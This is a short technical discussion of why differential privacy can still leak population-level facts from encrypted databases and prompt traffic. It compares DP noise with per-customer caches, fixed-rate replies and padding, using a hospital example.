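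A scheme can satisfy DP and still reveal information that encryption was meant to hide. Suppose the hospital stores 10,000 encrypted records, and the server sees the number of matches for each search with Laplace noise at ε = 1. If 2,000 patients are in their seventies, the count the server sees for that group will be within 3 of the true number about 95% of the time. After a few more searches, the server knows the age distribution of the hospital's patients. DP permits this because it protects individuals, not facts about populations. But the hospital encrypted its records to keep the server from learning anything about them, including their overall statistics.

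The two hypotheses in the NIST draft's test are that most patients are over 70 and that most are under 30. Databases matching these hypotheses differ in thousands of records, so they are not neighbours, and DP at ε = 1 allows the server to tell them apart.

Prompts raise the same difficulty. If the privacy unit is one message, an observer may still learn that Alice spent an hour asking about anxiety, because that fact does not depend on any single message. Hiding it requires a unit of at least the whole conversation, which takes much more noise. It is often better to give each customer a separate cache, or to send answers at a fixed rate, since these measures are meant to reveal nothing about the content.

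The objection is weaker for side channels around a DP release. The hospital has already decided that the public may learn roughly how many patients have a disease, and it wants to hide only what each patient contributes. Protecting the reply time with the same privacy unit fits that aim. The hospital can then add the privacy losses from the count and the reply time and publish the total, which a general assurance that the leaks are small would not allow.

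Hiding everything can also add far too much overhead, as worst-case padding would have done for the taxi query that Xu and colleagues studied. Pöllman and Tang do not reject DP access patterns outright, and they propose a general security definition for them and two techniques for reducing the leakage.

The hospital could use both approaches in one service. Random delays would limit what the reply time reveals about each patient's records, and separate caches would keep one analyst from learning another's questions.
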